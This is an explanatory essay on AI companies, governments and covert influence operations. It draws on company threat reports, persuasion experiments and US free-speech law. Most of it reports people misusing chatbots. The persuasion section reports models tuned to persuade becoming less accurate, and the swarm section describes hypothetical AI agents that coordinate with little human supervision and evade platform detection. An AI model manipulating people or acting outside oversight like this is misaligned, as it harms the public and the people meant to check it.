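# Should AI companies work with governments against covert influence operations, despite censorship concerns?

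## What do AI companies share about covert influence operations, and with whom?

A covert influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics that hides who is behind it. Governments and political parties run these operations, as do firms that sell them as a service. They typically use fake social media accounts and invented news outlets, and nearly all now include some AI-generated text, images or video. Every network in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) used generative AI in some form.

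Companies look for covert influence operations that use their products, close the accounts and often publish what they find. They also pass evidence to one another. They exchange it with governments too, though how much is hard to establish from outside. This exchange with governments is contested, and much of the argument depends on what is shared and with whom. Supporters argue that no single company or agency sees a whole campaign. Critics answer that officials who can talk privately to a company about propaganda can also pressure it to suppress lawful speech.

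### What makes an operation covert

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as attempts to shape opinion "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". The deception concerns the source, so the content may be false, slanted or accurate.

Covert operations hide who is speaking, which sets them apart from several things people often confuse with them. Misinformation is false content, whoever spreads it, and many people who share it believe it. Open state propaganda comes from a government outlet under its own name, so the audience can find out who is speaking. A German voter who writes that Berlin should stop arming Ukraine is expressing a sincere opinion. If an operator in Russia posts the same sentence under an invented German name, it becomes part of a covert operation.

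Meta bases its enforcement on this distinction. It uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people, and says it removes them for how they behave, regardless of what they post or whether they are foreign or domestic. The cases in the August report fit this rule reasonably well. They include Russian and Iranian networks, but also one from Ukraine and Bulgaria whose 88 accounts argued for supporting Ukraine's army. One of the Russian networks promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy, which a rule against false content would not have covered.

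Other companies draw the boundary less sharply. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, uses a broader definition in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), under which operators "typically", but not always, conceal their part. One of its nine influence cases concerns people who used Claude to write copy for Sputnik and RT, Russian state outlets that publish under their own names. The distribution did involve concealment, since outlets repeated each other's stories so that a claim looked independently confirmed, and a supposedly independent Telegram channel carried the same material. But an employee preparing on-screen captions for a state broadcaster is producing open propaganda by the definition used here. Anthropic may have good reasons to ban such a user, even though the work is not covert in the way that posing as a German voter is.

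In May 2026, Google closed 157 YouTube channels that it linked to the United States and that supported one American party against another, according to its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026). If deception is the test, these channels fail it like any others. But because they concerned domestic politics, government involvement in the decision to close them would make people nervous.

### What each company can see

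An AI company can see an influence operation while it is being prepared, through the operators' prompts, drafts, and sometimes office paperwork. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. In another, a man in rural Bangladesh ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Evidence of intent is rarely that plain, and no social media platform would have had it. But Anthropic can't see what happens to the content after it is published, so it relies on public sources and data from other companies for that.

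The platform sees roughly what the AI company does not, including which accounts log in from the same place, who follows them, how far a post travels and who pays for the advertising. It does not see the instruction that produced the post or the campaign plan behind it. Governments may hold evidence that neither company has, such as intercepted messages or bank records.

These parties exchange threat intelligence, meaning evidence about who is running an operation and how, such as account details, web domains and working methods. They can share it in five ways, and the rest of the argument depends on distinguishing between these ways.

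- Publication: a company reports openly, as OpenAI did on August 25, 2026, when it posted its findings about a fake think tank.
- Peer sharing: one company gives evidence to another. In May 2026 Google blocked two Hungarian-language domains from Google News with the help of a lead from Meta.
- Disclosure: a company gives evidence to a government. Anthropic reports sharing intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".
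- Government tip: an agency gives a company evidence and asks for no action. It might tell a platform, for instance, that forty accounts all log in from one office in St Petersburg.
- Removal request: a government asks for action, as when an election official asks a platform to take down a post with the wrong polling date.

An agency explicitly asks a company to act on someone's speech only when it sends a removal request. But a company may treat a tip as an unspoken request if the agency that sent it has power over the company's business.

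### The International Burke Institute

The fake think tank case of August 2026 is the best recent example of an AI company sharing evidence with a platform, because both the company and the platform published their part of what happened.

OpenAI traced social media posts that looked AI-generated to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote their prompts in Russian. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the users connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They also told ChatGPT to remove any sign in the language that the author was Russian. Most of the output was short English comments for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Many of them promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. One operator also produced German posts attacking Ukraine, the EU and the German government for a Telegram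 channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). Another had ChatGPT draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity.

The comments led OpenAI's investigators to the institute's website, where most of the content was not made with ChatGPT. They checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name. For example, a Migration Policy Institute study was credited to an Australian food scientist. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also listed Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, who told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, that she had no connection with it. The institute did publish its own "sovereignty index", which favored Russia and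 marked down Western countries.

OpenAI banned the accounts, which cut off the supply of comments from ChatGPT. It could do little else alone, because the website, Telegram channels and social media profiles were on other companies' services. It gave information to Meta, but neither company has publicly described that information or said when OpenAI shared it.

Meta says that information led it to a network of 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. The network had spent around $6,400 on advertising, paid in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, and had about 200 followers on each platform. Meta's team also found details missing from OpenAI's account. The operators had invented analysts, journalists and former officials on Instagram, using AI-generated faces and videos of them speaking to the camera. They had also posted fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real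 academic hosting sites. Meta removed the network, described it in the August report and put technical indicators on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, where other investigators can download them.

The institute has rejected the finding, and argues that third parties who cite its work are not thereby its partners. Anyone can check the copied articles and borrowed names, which look bad for the institute. The Russian origin is harder for outsiders to check, because the evidence is account data that only OpenAI and Meta hold. Meta had its own data but started from OpenAI's lead, so the two companies' findings are not fully independent. Neither company names a sponsor. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. It could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia, though a security service might be able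 to.

The operation had a small audience, and OpenAI put it at the low end of level three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far such campaigns spread. A week after OpenAI's report, Brandt noted in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the website was still online and posting. Brandt, who once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, concludes from the case that AI companies should report regularly, as social media companies learned to do over the past decade. Regular reports would give other companies something to act on and researchers a record to work from. Accepting this argument for publication doesn't require taking a view on private contact with governments.

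### An operator with more than one model

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the most instructive case on the limits of what a single company can see. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI connects to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. The plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

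So the refusal had not stopped the operation, and OpenAI learned this only because the user had ChatGPT edit the status report. Investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes that OpenAI's models did not appear to have made.

Other reports by the same user described a much larger operation, with 300 operators in one province and teams that had tested the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. If the reports are accurate, they show a limit to what sharing among AI companies can achieve. When a model runs on the operator's own hardware, its developer never receives the prompts, so nobody can refuse, detect or report them. Traces appear only once the posts reach a platform.

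OpenAI also lacked evidence that only the platforms could supply. The user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints against his replies until X restricted his account. OpenAI could see that the account was restricted in late November 2025, but only X could confirm whether the complaints existed and whether they caused the restriction. The user also wrote that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. If so, the platforms caught a fair part of that campaign months before OpenAI published anything, which suggests they can detect at least some operations without help from AI companies.

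According to the user, a Chinese security official described how operators forged documents from a US county court and presented them to a social media platform, hoping to trigger a takedown. The user said the operators did not complete the attempt, but that the official thought it had potential. Platforms therefore have reason to want a reliable way to check official-looking demands with the real authority, and to be slow to act on informal requests.

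Earlier public reports by OpenAI and Meta gave OpenAI context for one of the prompts, without the need for a private channel. The prompt mentioned a website that published dissidents' personal details, and OpenAI recognized the site because it had exposed it in May 2024. The site had belonged to Spamouflage, a Chinese operation that Meta publicly tied to people in Chinese law enforcement in 2023.

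### What five companies publish

Meta has the longest record of public reporting, beginning in September 2017. It published roughly one report a month through 2020 and 2021, then moved to quarterly reports in 2022 and twice-yearly reports in late 2025. The reports still give the number of accounts in each operation, where they came from, whom they targeted, how many followers they had and what they spent on advertising. Meta also publishes technical indicators on GitHub. With only two reports a year, Meta may not report an operation aimed at a spring election until August. This happened with the Russian networks that targeted Hungary's election this year, although Meta removed the accounts before the vote.

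OpenAI has published reports since 2024, about every four months over the past two years, and covered the Burke Institute in a separate report. Its accounts are longer and more narrative than Meta's. They usually describe who the operators appear to be, what they asked the model for, where the output surfaced and how many people seem to have seen it.

Anthropic began publishing threat reports in 2025, and its first described a network that sold influence as a service. Its September 2026 report describes a larger operation of this kind. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites in some 20 languages to a French advertising agency, LKM Company, after near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda appeared on them within three minutes of each other. The network took whatever political side its current customer seemed to want. Anthropic published a sample of the sites and their matching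 X accounts so that other companies could act. It reports less regularly than Meta, with three reports in 2025 and then none in the series for ten months.

Of the five companies, Google gives outsiders the least to check. Its Threat Intelligence Group publishes long analyses, such as *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), which covers the network of pro-Russian campaigns. Google reports removals separately in a quarterly bulletin, which was still called the *TAG Bulletin* at the end of last year. A typical entry is two sentences long and gives a number of channels, a language and a political slant. Entries about one Chinese network cover 9,173 YouTube channels between April and June 2026 but don't explain how Google identified them. Many entries name no country of origin. In May, for example, Google closed 142 channels that criticized the South Korean government in Korean,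 and readers can't tell whether a foreign state, a local party or somebody else ran them.

Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center tracks influence campaigns by governments, and during the 2024 US presidential race it produced five reports on Russian, Iranian and Chinese efforts. The election reports on the center's page are all from that year. The company still publishes its annual security survey, but none of the ten main takeaways in the summary from Microsoft (2026) mentions influence operations.

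People outside the companies rely heavily on this information. For example, *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026), a Brennan Center analysis of how foreign states are changing their tactics, draws on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors.

### What they tell governments

The companies give very little detail about what they share and with whom. Microsoft is the most direct. It lists sharing intelligence with democratic governments among the center's purposes, but does not specify which governments or what kind of intelligence. Anthropic's report opens with a general statement about authorities, but the recipients it names in the Iranian and Russian state-media cases are industry and research partners. OpenAI mentions working with authorities in its chapters on scams, but its accounts of the Chinese operator and the Burke Institute do not mention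 giving information to any government. Google's bulletin does not address the subject.

In the fraud chapter of its August report, Meta names the US Department of Justice and the Royal Thai Police as partners and counts 63 arrests to which its intelligence contributed. The chapter on influence operations cites the Justice Department for having tied a Russian organization to an earlier campaign, but it names no agency as a partner or as a recipient of Meta's intelligence. Elsewhere Meta refers in general terms to sharing information with governments "across a variety of threats". The published record does not show why the two chapters differ. Meta may have had less to share about influence operations, since running fake accounts is often not a crime, or companies may have learned to keep quiet about contacts with officials where politics is involved.

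Tips from governments are just as hard to find. Where Meta and Google credit an outside lead in their latest influence cases, it comes from another company or from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, a research group that studies online manipulation. Anthropic credits the investigators of All Eyes on Wagner for its Central African case. Companies may be leaving agencies out of the credits, but there may also be fewer tips to credit. In the autumn of 2024 US intelligence, law enforcement and cybersecurity agencies were publishing findings of their own, as Microsoft's *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024) records, and the Trump administration has since scaled back that work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*

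## How much harm do these operations do, and does AI add to it?

Working with governments puts some lawful speech at risk, so the case for it depends on how much damage covert operations do. Many of the operations that companies expose reach almost nobody, though a few have placed stories in real news outlets. AI makes the content cheaper to produce and more fluent, but there is much less evidence that it helps operators find an audience or change what people think.

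### Measuring how far an operation spreads

OpenAI rates its cases on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo set out in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Nimmo now works on OpenAI's investigations team. The scale ranks an operation by where its content appears, using evidence that outsiders can observe.

| Category | What it takes | OpenAI's cases from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content stays in one community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" (Chinese posts about US trade and technology policy) |
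| 2 | Content reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both | Social media comments from Iran's "Bogus Bylines" |
| 3 | Content reaches several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute, at the low end |
| 4 | News media outside the operation carry the content | Articles from "Bogus Bylines" |
| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it | Russia's "Dark Clark" |
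| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

The Burke Institute, the fake think tank that OpenAI and Meta exposed in August, shows how little it takes to qualify as Category 3. Its typical social media posts got few views, but OpenAI found that the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The scale measures spread, which is only loosely related to harm. A single remark by one politician can lift an operation to Category 5 even if nobody changed their mind, while a campaign that frightens a dissident into silence could stay in Category 1. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for others. Under the stricter test in SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), influence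 means a change in behavior compared with what would probably have happened anyway, which counts of views and followers are far from showing.

### Dark Clark: a hoax in Lima's schools

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, OpenAI described the first Category 5 operation it had reported. The operators worked from Russia and mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They sometimes also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

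The rating is based on an episode in Peru. In May 2026 the operators used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is hated in Poland because he led a wartime nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about the event then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who profess support for Bandera from entry.

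The press reports and the politician's response are public, but the claim that Russians prompted them comes from the operators' own memos, which OpenAI could read because the operators had ChatGPT write them. OpenAI warns that the operators sometimes boasted of results they had not caused, and that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". For instance, they took credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that investigators had previously linked that story to Politology, a Russian influence network. OpenAI could not tell whether Dark Clark belongs to Politology or was padding its reports with another team's work.

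The operation also ran a research platform called the Social Research Center, ostensibly about India's relations with Latin America. Under the name Mia Clark, the operators hired researchers in the region, paid their salaries and directed their work. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI believes the staff worked in good faith and did not know their employer was Russian, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

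AI did little of this. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write up their activities for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did use it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims drew fact-checks and official denials. But what worked in Peru was an email from a fake official and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators used AI to save themselves work and that it helped get them caught.

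However, OpenAI can speak only for ChatGPT. The research group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. If the two groups are connected, some of the content may have come from Claude, whose use OpenAI cannot see.

### Bogus Bylines: seven invented journalists

AI mattered more to the Iranian operation in the same report. Its operators invented seven journalists, gave most of them American biographies, and pitched their articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names, published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They were mainly about the war between the US and Iran.

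One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", warned Americans about the consequences of the war in a column for a small Florida newspaper (Mina 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*). Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News. Hoskins also appeared on the progressive American site Daily Kos, but in a community section where anyone can post without staff review, so that placement shows much less than an editor's acceptance would.

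The Iran-based operators prompted ChatGPT in Persian to polish long articles, draft pitches to editors and prepare internal reports. They also had it write batches of social media comments that portrayed the US as aggressive, Israel as an unreliable ally and Iran as a victim, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles on news sites* (2026). The comments got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category 2 and the articles Category 4.

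Linvill thinks AI was more than a shortcut in this case, because it gave the articles language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Linvill also thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled to do that a few years ago. This is the best evidence in the 2026 cases that AI extended an operation's reach, since poor English would probably have put editors off, but it is one expert's judgment about what would have happened without AI. A competent human translator could have done the same job for more money.

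It is unclear how many people read the articles. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but an opinion column by an unknown freelancer may reach only a tiny part of that audience. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm. A firm working for hire would have reason to care more about how many articles it placed than about how many people read them.

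The case also suggests that companies' findings do not always reach the people who need them. The byline "Michael Harrison" had already surfaced in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). The network was still getting articles published seven months later. OpenAI says it has shared information on both October cases with the relevant authorities, which makes them rare public examples of disclosing influence operations to governments. A published list of names would probably have helped a small newspaper's opinion editor more than that disclosure did.

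### Reach as the bottleneck

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It finds that operations that place content in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. This is plausible, because an established outlet brings readers and some credibility. But OpenAI can only count the operations it caught. And if it measured reach with the Breakout Scale, the result follows partly from the scale's definition, which puts an operation in Category 4 when it gets into the news media.

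The finding supports the sceptics about AI, who argue that operators have always lacked willing listeners rather than things to say. According to KQED, Nimmo said in 2024 that AI helps operators produce more and translate better, but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier similarly argued that because most people get their news from a few mainstream sources, a larger supply of falsehoods need not mean that people consume more of them.

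Meta's August 2026 report mostly fits this view. Meta describes AI-generated content as a "near-standard component" of influence operations, which it says was not true a year earlier. But its investigators found the networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and connections between accounts, all of which are hard to disguise with better writing. Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent campaign, keeps trying to buy advertisements, and Meta says its systems typically block them before anyone sees them. This is somewhat reassuring, but a network that had learned to evade behavioral detection would be missing from the report.

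The same report describes an Israeli firm that apparently sold influence to several clients. The firm connected an AI model to clusters of automated accounts, which wrote relevant comments under its main accounts' posts to make them look popular, so that platforms would show them to more people. The network's Instagram accounts had about 248,000 followers, and it had spent only around $100 on advertising. Some of those followers may also have been fake, but the operators were still using AI to work on distribution, which the sceptics' argument assumes AI can't do.

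### What the persuasion experiments measure

Experiments make AI look more dangerous than investigations of real operations do. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues had the model GPT-3 write articles making the same points as six articles from real covert campaigns, then tested both kinds on 8,221 Americans. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models would presumably do at least as well.

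In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a campaign with Russian ties. After the site started using GPT-3 in September 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Participants in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones. These findings don't show whether the site gained readers as a result.

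Talking with a chatbot can change people's political opinions substantially. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and a model optimized for persuasion moved it by about 16. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

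In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. The effects were larger in similar experiments in Canada and Poland, where opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

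None of these numbers can be applied to a real campaign. The researchers paid people to read an article or talk to a chatbot for several minutes, with nobody presenting the opposing case, and usually asked for their opinion right afterwards. A covert operator has to compete for the attention of somebody scrolling past. The operators in OpenAI's 2026 cases also posted short comments and placed articles, and did not hold long political conversations with voters like those in the chatbot experiments.

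Older field evidence points the other way from the laboratory evidence. Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposure to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and most of them already identified strongly as Republicans. The researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study shows that an operation can produce millions of impressions and still mostly reach people who agree with it, but it covers one platform and predates generative AI, so its findings may not hold now.

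### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), argue that future influence operations could escape these limits. They describe large groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, remember earlier exchanges and coordinate with little human supervision. Such agents could join a community, learn its customs, test which messages work and make it seem that many independent people share a view.

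If this worked, it would undermine two of the main reasons not to worry. The agents could build an audience by joining conversations, which would ease the distribution problem. They could also vary their behavior, leaving fewer of the patterns platforms now use to find networks.

The paper is a forecast, and there is still little evidence that swarms are in use. Meta said in August that it had not seen threat actors deploy agents of this kind extensively at scale. But it also called the defenders' advantage "likely not indefinite", and the Israeli network's automated comments look like a crude early version of a swarm. AI agents are improving quickly, so I would be wary of assuming that future campaigns will be as ineffective as past ones.

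### How far to trust the companies' evidence

Almost everything known about AI's part in these operations comes from companies that sell AI, which can have a stake in what they report. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers debates that concern OpenAI's own business.

The June report covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI says likely originated in China. In "Data Center Bandwagon", the users posed as Americans and made comments and comic strips claiming that data centers were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They posted these on X with links to real news stories about the power grid. OpenAI thinks the operators likely worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. In "Tech and Tariffs", the users attacked US trade and technology policy and asked for cartoons that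 showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI tied them to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data.

OpenAI depends on new data centers, and local opposition to them is widespread and sincere. That opposition blocked or delayed dozens of US projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by The Next Web (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) observed that the company's claims echoed recent rhetoric from others in the industry. OpenAI's report also uses language better suited to a policy campaign than an investigation, calling AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and warning of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics".

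OpenAI's findings are more measured than the language around them. OpenAI says that the operators exploited existing concerns, that neither campaign appears to have gained much authentic engagement, and that it found no meaningful breakout. It put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category 1. These admissions are easier to believe because the company has an interest in portraying its opponents as dupes of Beijing. It gave the data center campaign no separate rating, which is odd because that case got most of the attention.

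Outsiders can check some of this. The posts on X were public, and X had suspended accounts in the network that targeted OpenAI, apparently on its own initiative. But the evidence for a link to China consists of prompts in Simplified Chinese, VPN use and uploaded work reports, and only OpenAI can see the full record, so readers have to take much of the attribution on trust. For "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI inferred a connection to China's public security system partly from the vocabulary in the prompts, and said it could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

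Evidence from a second company can help. OpenAI used Anthropic's 2025 report exposing an influence operation to recognize an actor it had disrupted the year before, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Neither company could have made that connection from its own accounts alone. Data from X would be an even better check on the June findings, because X has its own records and no particular stake in whether ChatGPT's critics are real.

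Commercial interest can also lead a company to downplay a threat. OpenAI said it was most struck by how closely the October operations resembled those from before AI. The details of Dark Clark fit that conclusion, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, because the operators used its product.

Politicians can act even when the evidence of harm is weak. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate China-linked propagandists who try to turn Americans against data centers. The chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee has raised similar concerns with the Trump administration. The propagandists' fake accounts repeated an argument that many Americans make sincerely about their own electricity bills, so an investigation that started from the argument instead of the accounts would soon reach people with no connection to China.

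## When does government contact with a company become censorship?

US law lets officials send a company evidence, criticize its decisions and ask it to take down a post. They may not threaten to punish the company, or offer it leniency, to get it to suppress speech they could not lawfully suppress themselves. Critics call this kind of informal pressure jawboning. The rule is hard to apply because a polite email from an agency that can fine the company may be as effective as a threat. Most of the evidence about where the legal limit lies also comes from disputes over Covid-19 posts, not covert propaganda.

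### The critics' case

The critics argue that officials pressed platforms to suppress posts, that the platforms removed lawful speech because of that pressure, and that work that began by targeting foreign propaganda expanded to Americans' opinions.

The evidence of pressure is strong. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) recounts that White House officials spent much of 2021 pushing Facebook to do more about vaccine misinformation. One wrote that they were "considering our options on what to do about it". Another, annoyed that a post was still up, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". In public, White House spokespeople raised possible changes to antitrust law and to Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for their users' posts.

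It is harder to show that the pressure caused removals. The House Judiciary Committee, under the Republican Jim Jordan, published internal Facebook messages in a May 2024 staff report, which Justice Samuel Alito cites in his dissent in *Murthy*. In one message, a Facebook executive wrote that the company had removed posts about a laboratory origin for Covid-19 "because we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". This is close to an admission that pressure caused removals under one policy. But the majority notes that Facebook announced wider Covid-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. The committee's documents date the change on laboratory-origin posts to the same month and attribute it to "tense conversations with the new Administration". These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the case never reached a trial that might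 have resolved the conflict.

The best example of foreign-influence work affecting domestic speech is the Hunter Biden laptop story. Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms about a possible Russian operation to leak hacked material. Several platforms then suppressed a news report about the laptop, believing that it came from such an operation. The laptop was real, and according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, the district court found that the FBI had held it since December 2019 and declined to comment when Facebook asked. The Supreme Court's account describes a general warning about leaks and no request to suppress this story, but the warning alone may have led platforms to suppress it.

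Critics also point to the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda abroad. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA, 2025) represented two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, in a lawsuit against the department. It says the center financed "enterprises that blacklisted domestic news organizations", referring to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rate the reliability of news sites. According to *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (DiResta, 2026), the center gave the index a $100,000 award and promoted NewsGuard in a directory of tools. NewsGuard says that no State Department money paid for its ratings of American outlets. The department therefore supported firms that also rated domestic media, but nobody has proved that its support caused the outlets' losses.

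Jordan has since turned to AI. In March 2025 he wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked for records of contacts in which the Biden administration might have pressed them to restrict lawful speech in their AI models. He was much more concerned with what chatbots refuse to say than with companies closing propaganda accounts. Still, a company that expects Congress to demand its correspondence with officials has a reason to avoid even useful contacts.

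### The researchers' answer

Jordan's committee also accused academics. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a center that studied online manipulation, helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which looked for false claims about voting in 2020 and reported some of them to platforms. The committee argued that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used the partnership to do what it could not lawfully do itself.

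The researchers replied that they chose what to study and had no power to remove anything. By their own count, platforms acted on about a third of the links they reported, labeling them more often than deleting them. They also consider reporting a post to a platform to be protected speech. *Murthy* gives them some support. Jim Hoft, who runs the news site The Gateway Pundit, cited a CISA spreadsheet that listed one of the site's articles. The Supreme Court observed that the partnership, not CISA, had flagged the article, and that the spreadsheet did not show whether Twitter had acted on it.

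This answers the charge of censorship better than that of closeness to the government. Until mid-2022, CISA also forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation to platforms, and a Twitter employee may not have carefully distinguished a professor's complaint from one passed on by an agency.

The dispute hurt the observatory. Stanford had to pay lawyers to deal with lawsuits and congressional demands, the founding director left, and in 2024 the university let most of the remaining staff's contracts lapse. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure, and said the observatory's founding grants were running out.

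### The coercion test

The U.S. Supreme Court established the basic rule in 1963, in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan*. A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of publications that it thought would corrupt the young. Its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited to ask what the distributor had done in response. The distributor stopped selling the listed publications. The commission had no power to ban anything and said it was only giving advice. The Court held that the distributor had not complied voluntarily and that the scheme violated the First Amendment.

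The justices unanimously reaffirmed this in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, then New York's insurance and banking regulator, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court took the allegations as true, because the case was at an early stage. It asked whether a reasonable person could understand her conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the NRA's speech, and concluded that they could. It also endorsed four factors that lower courts use as a guide:

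- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

No single factor decides a case. An official without direct authority can still coerce, as the Rhode Island commission did, and an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts sometimes find the line between persuasion and coercion unclear. But the principle does not depend on what kind of business is pressured. It has protected speakers when officials pressured a book distributor and an insurer, so it should also apply when they pressure an AI company.

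### What *Murthy* left undecided

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in 2022. Judge Terry Doughty, in Louisiana, ordered many of them to stop urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, narrowed the order but agreed that officials had probably coerced or "significantly encouraged" the platforms. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed 6 to 3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that the defendants caused and the court could remedy.

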